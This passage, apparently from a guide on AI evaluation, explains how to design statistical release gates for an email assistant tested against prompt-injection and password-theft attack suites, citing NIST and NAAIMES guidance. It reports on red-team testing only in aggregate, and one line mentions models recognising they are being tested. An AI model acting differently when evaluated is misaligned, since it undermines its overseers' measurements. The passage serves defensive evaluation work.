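A one-point limit is lenient near the top of the scale, where a fall from 99.5% to 98.5% triples the attack success rate. The developer could instead limit the ratio, for example to no more than a doubling, but ratios of small numbers vary a lot by chance. If two identical versions each average five successful attacks per run, the second will have at least twice as many as the first about 18% of the time. With so few successful attacks, it makes more sense to use the one-point limit and have somebody read every new one.

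### False blocks from twenty categories

A developer who worries about averages may test every category separately, but false alarms then add up, as they do over *AgentAssay*'s scenarios. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If the tests share a cause of error, such as one unreliable judge, the false alarms tend to occur together and the figure is lower. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a catalogue of testing practices, includes a correction for the opposite problem, in which someone claims that a system beats others on several benchmarks at once.

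The table compares some remedies. It assumes that a category's test would normally catch a serious weakness there 80% of the time.

| Remedy | Sound version blocked | Weakness caught | Extra cases for a sound version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 80% | None |
| Allow each test a false-alarm rate of only 0.25% | 4.9% | 37% | None |
| The same, with twice as many cases | 4.9% | 76% | 100% |
| Retest flagged categories on new cases, and block only after two failures | 4.9% | 64% | 5% on average |
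| Let only three severe categories block, and send the rest to review | 14% | 80% in those three | None |

Retesting is the best option here because it catches far more than the stricter test does and needs, on average, only one extra category's worth of cases. It can easily turn into rerunning a test until it passes, so the team has to commit to the procedure before the first run, use new cases and stop after one retest.

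The remedies are different if the gate requires proof that each category is safe, rather than only checking for signs of weakness. A version with one unsafe category can then be released only if it passes that category's test by luck. This happens at most 5% of the time, however many other tests there are, so the developer doesn't need to correct for the number of tests to limit wrong releases. But a safe version with a 95% chance of passing each category's test passes all 20 only 36% of the time, and the only legitimate way to raise that figure is to run more cases.

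### Limits that bind and limits that call for review

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what should happen when a version misses a threshold. A binding threshold stops the release, while other thresholds trigger a review of the evidence, after which the version may still be released. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* leaves the question open. It proposes that reliability thresholds "inform" deployment decisions, but it models them on aircraft certification, where a system that misses its target doesn't enter service.

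The best argument for review is that blocking a release can also cause harm. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the current assistant, and the new version fixes it but scores 1.2 points lower on the attack suite, where the limit is a one-point drop. A binding gate would keep every user on the flawed version. A release can also miss a limit because a test case is faulty or the judge misclassifies a new style of refusal, and a person can find that out in an afternoon.

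The argument for binding limits is that reviewers who want to ship will nearly always find a reason to waive a limit. Whether that's true depends on the reviewers. A developer can check by slipping a deliberately weakened version into the review queue, as in a planted-weakness test, and seeing whether anyone stops it. It could also count exceptions. If reviewers have waived the same limit at nine of the last ten releases, it isn't working as a limit, and the developer should either enforce it or replace it with one it believes in.

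The sensible compromise is to make limits binding for severe outcomes and have the other limits trigger a review. The person who grants an exception shouldn't be the one whose launch depends on it. A head of security who would have to deal with any stolen mail is a better choice than a product manager. Whoever grants the exception should record the limit and the reason, and the exception should expire at the next release. It can also carry a condition, such as shipping the assistant without permission to send mail to new addresses.

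Moving the limit after seeing the results is worse than granting an exception, because it leaves no exception on record to count. A version with a true pass rate of 95% has about a 0.1% chance of reaching 97% on a suite of 1,000 independent cases. If the team is willing to lower the limit to 96% whenever that would save a release, the version's chance of passing rises to about 8%. This can happen without bad faith, because the 97% limit was usually somewhat arbitrary and someone will point that out.

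When a limit needs to change, the new value should apply from the next release onwards, whether it is higher or lower. If the team finds broken cases, it can repair them and rescore both versions without changing the limit.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to report

The main guidance on automated tests doesn't set limits for developers to adopt. NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and divides them into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

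According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators:

- document what they want to measure and how they will use the results;
- report uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors;
- avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

The Princeton comment adds that the draft encourages evaluators to consider reporting results for individual cases as well as totals, and that it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. None of these accounts mentions a numerical pass mark. A final version doesn't seem to have appeared by 24 November 2026, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on a different draft, SP 2400-801.

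The other main document is *Best Practice*, from July 2026, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests, and it builds on the NIST draft.

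It asks them to report results with standard errors or intervals, and to document:

- the purpose of the test and any part of the subject it leaves out;
- the model version, its provider, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort;
- whether the model's safeguards were on or off;
- the number of attempts at each item and the method of combining them;
- any signs in the model's output that it recognised the test.

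Evaluators should also keep full logs, including the judge's, and check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The network considers it best practice for evaluators to preregister by writing, reviewing and approving the planned experiments and a draft report before they get access to the model. A developer who did this for a release gate would find it much harder to change a limit afterwards.

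The network sets no limits on failure rates, errors, coverage or drops. Red-team testing and the interpretation of results are outside its scope, so it doesn't address attack suites. Its only percentages are rules of thumb for splitting the data, with 70–80% of items for tuning the test and 20–30% for the final result. A 1,000-case suite would leave 200 to 300 cases for the final result, and even if no attack succeeded in those cases, the test could only rule out success rates above about 1–1.5%. The network adds that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages.

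Legal requirements are no more specific about how stable results should be. According to *Beyond accuracy*, UK guidance recommends repeating identical prompts and the EU's AI Act requires consistent performance from high-risk systems, but the provisions the paper reviewed don't prescribe a common statistic for agreement between runs. Leaving the numbers open is reasonable, since the right limit for an email assistant would be entirely wrong for a model that helps with virology. However, a developer can follow all of this guidance and still release a version that fails half of its attack tests.

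### A gate for the email assistant

Before testing the new version, the hypothetical developer writes down the following:

- **Target:** the assistant with the same filters that customers will get.
- **Suite:** 1,000 attacks in 20 categories of 50, plus 300 separate attacks that try to steal passwords. Each gets one attempt. The suite has already caught a copy of the assistant with its email filter switched off.
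- **Judge:** one named version with fixed settings. People read every attack that it labels successful and 300 that it labels resisted.
- **Baseline:** a chosen earlier release, which resisted 995 of the same 1,000 attacks.
- **Missing results:** the team may repair the harness and rerun unscored cases once.
- **Exceptions:** only the head of security can grant one, in writing, and never for password theft.

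The judge's version belongs on the list because a small change can decide a close result. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies lessons from military wargaming to AI judges, gives the example of a judge that determines 15% of a score. Replacing that judge moves the score by at most 15%, but this can still reorder systems with close scores under a pass threshold. The judge in this suite decides nearly everything, so replacing it could have a much larger effect.

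The gate returns RELEASE if the version meets every limit. It returns REJECT if any password attack works, or if the results show with 95% confidence that more than 3% of attacks succeed. Otherwise, it returns HOLD. A task suite with its own limits runs alongside.

Suppose all 300 password attacks ran and failed, the human readers found no mistakes by the judge, and no category had more than three successes. The earlier results for the main suite then give this outcome.

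| Limit | Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is at most 3% | 18 of 940, upper limit 2.8% | Yes |
| Severe outcomes | No successes in at least 299 scored password attacks | 0 of 300 | Yes |
| Single categories | Fewer than 4 successes in 50, or a pass on 50 new cases | At most 3 | Yes, where tested |
| Coverage | At least 45 scored cases in every category | 10 multi-turn attacks | No |
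| Harness errors | Pass rate of at least 97% with missing cases counted as failures | 92.2% | No |
| Drop from baseline | At most 1 point on cases scored for both versions | 1.4 points | No |

The upper limit of 2.8% is one-sided because the gate depends only on how high the success rate could be. With the two-sided interval in *AgentAssay*'s rule, the version would have narrowly failed the gate. Either choice is defensible, so the developer has to choose before the run.

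A sound version would rarely fail the category rule. If 2% of attacks in each category succeed, there's a 30% chance that at least one category needs a retest, but less than a 1% chance that any category also fails the retest. If a weakness let 20% of the attacks in one category succeed, that category would have a 99% chance of failing both tests.

The verdict is HOLD. The team's first job is to repair the harness and rerun the 60 missing attacks, which could settle coverage and harness errors. The rerun can't settle the drop from the baseline, because the baseline let through 5 attacks in 1,000, which limits the new version to 15, and it has already let through 18. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since McNemar's test gives at least (18 − 5)² ÷ (18 + 5) = 7.3, well above the critical value of 3.84. Unless the head of security grants an exception, the version stays on hold until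 engineers have stopped at least three of the 18 attacks, and more if any of the missing 60 succeed.
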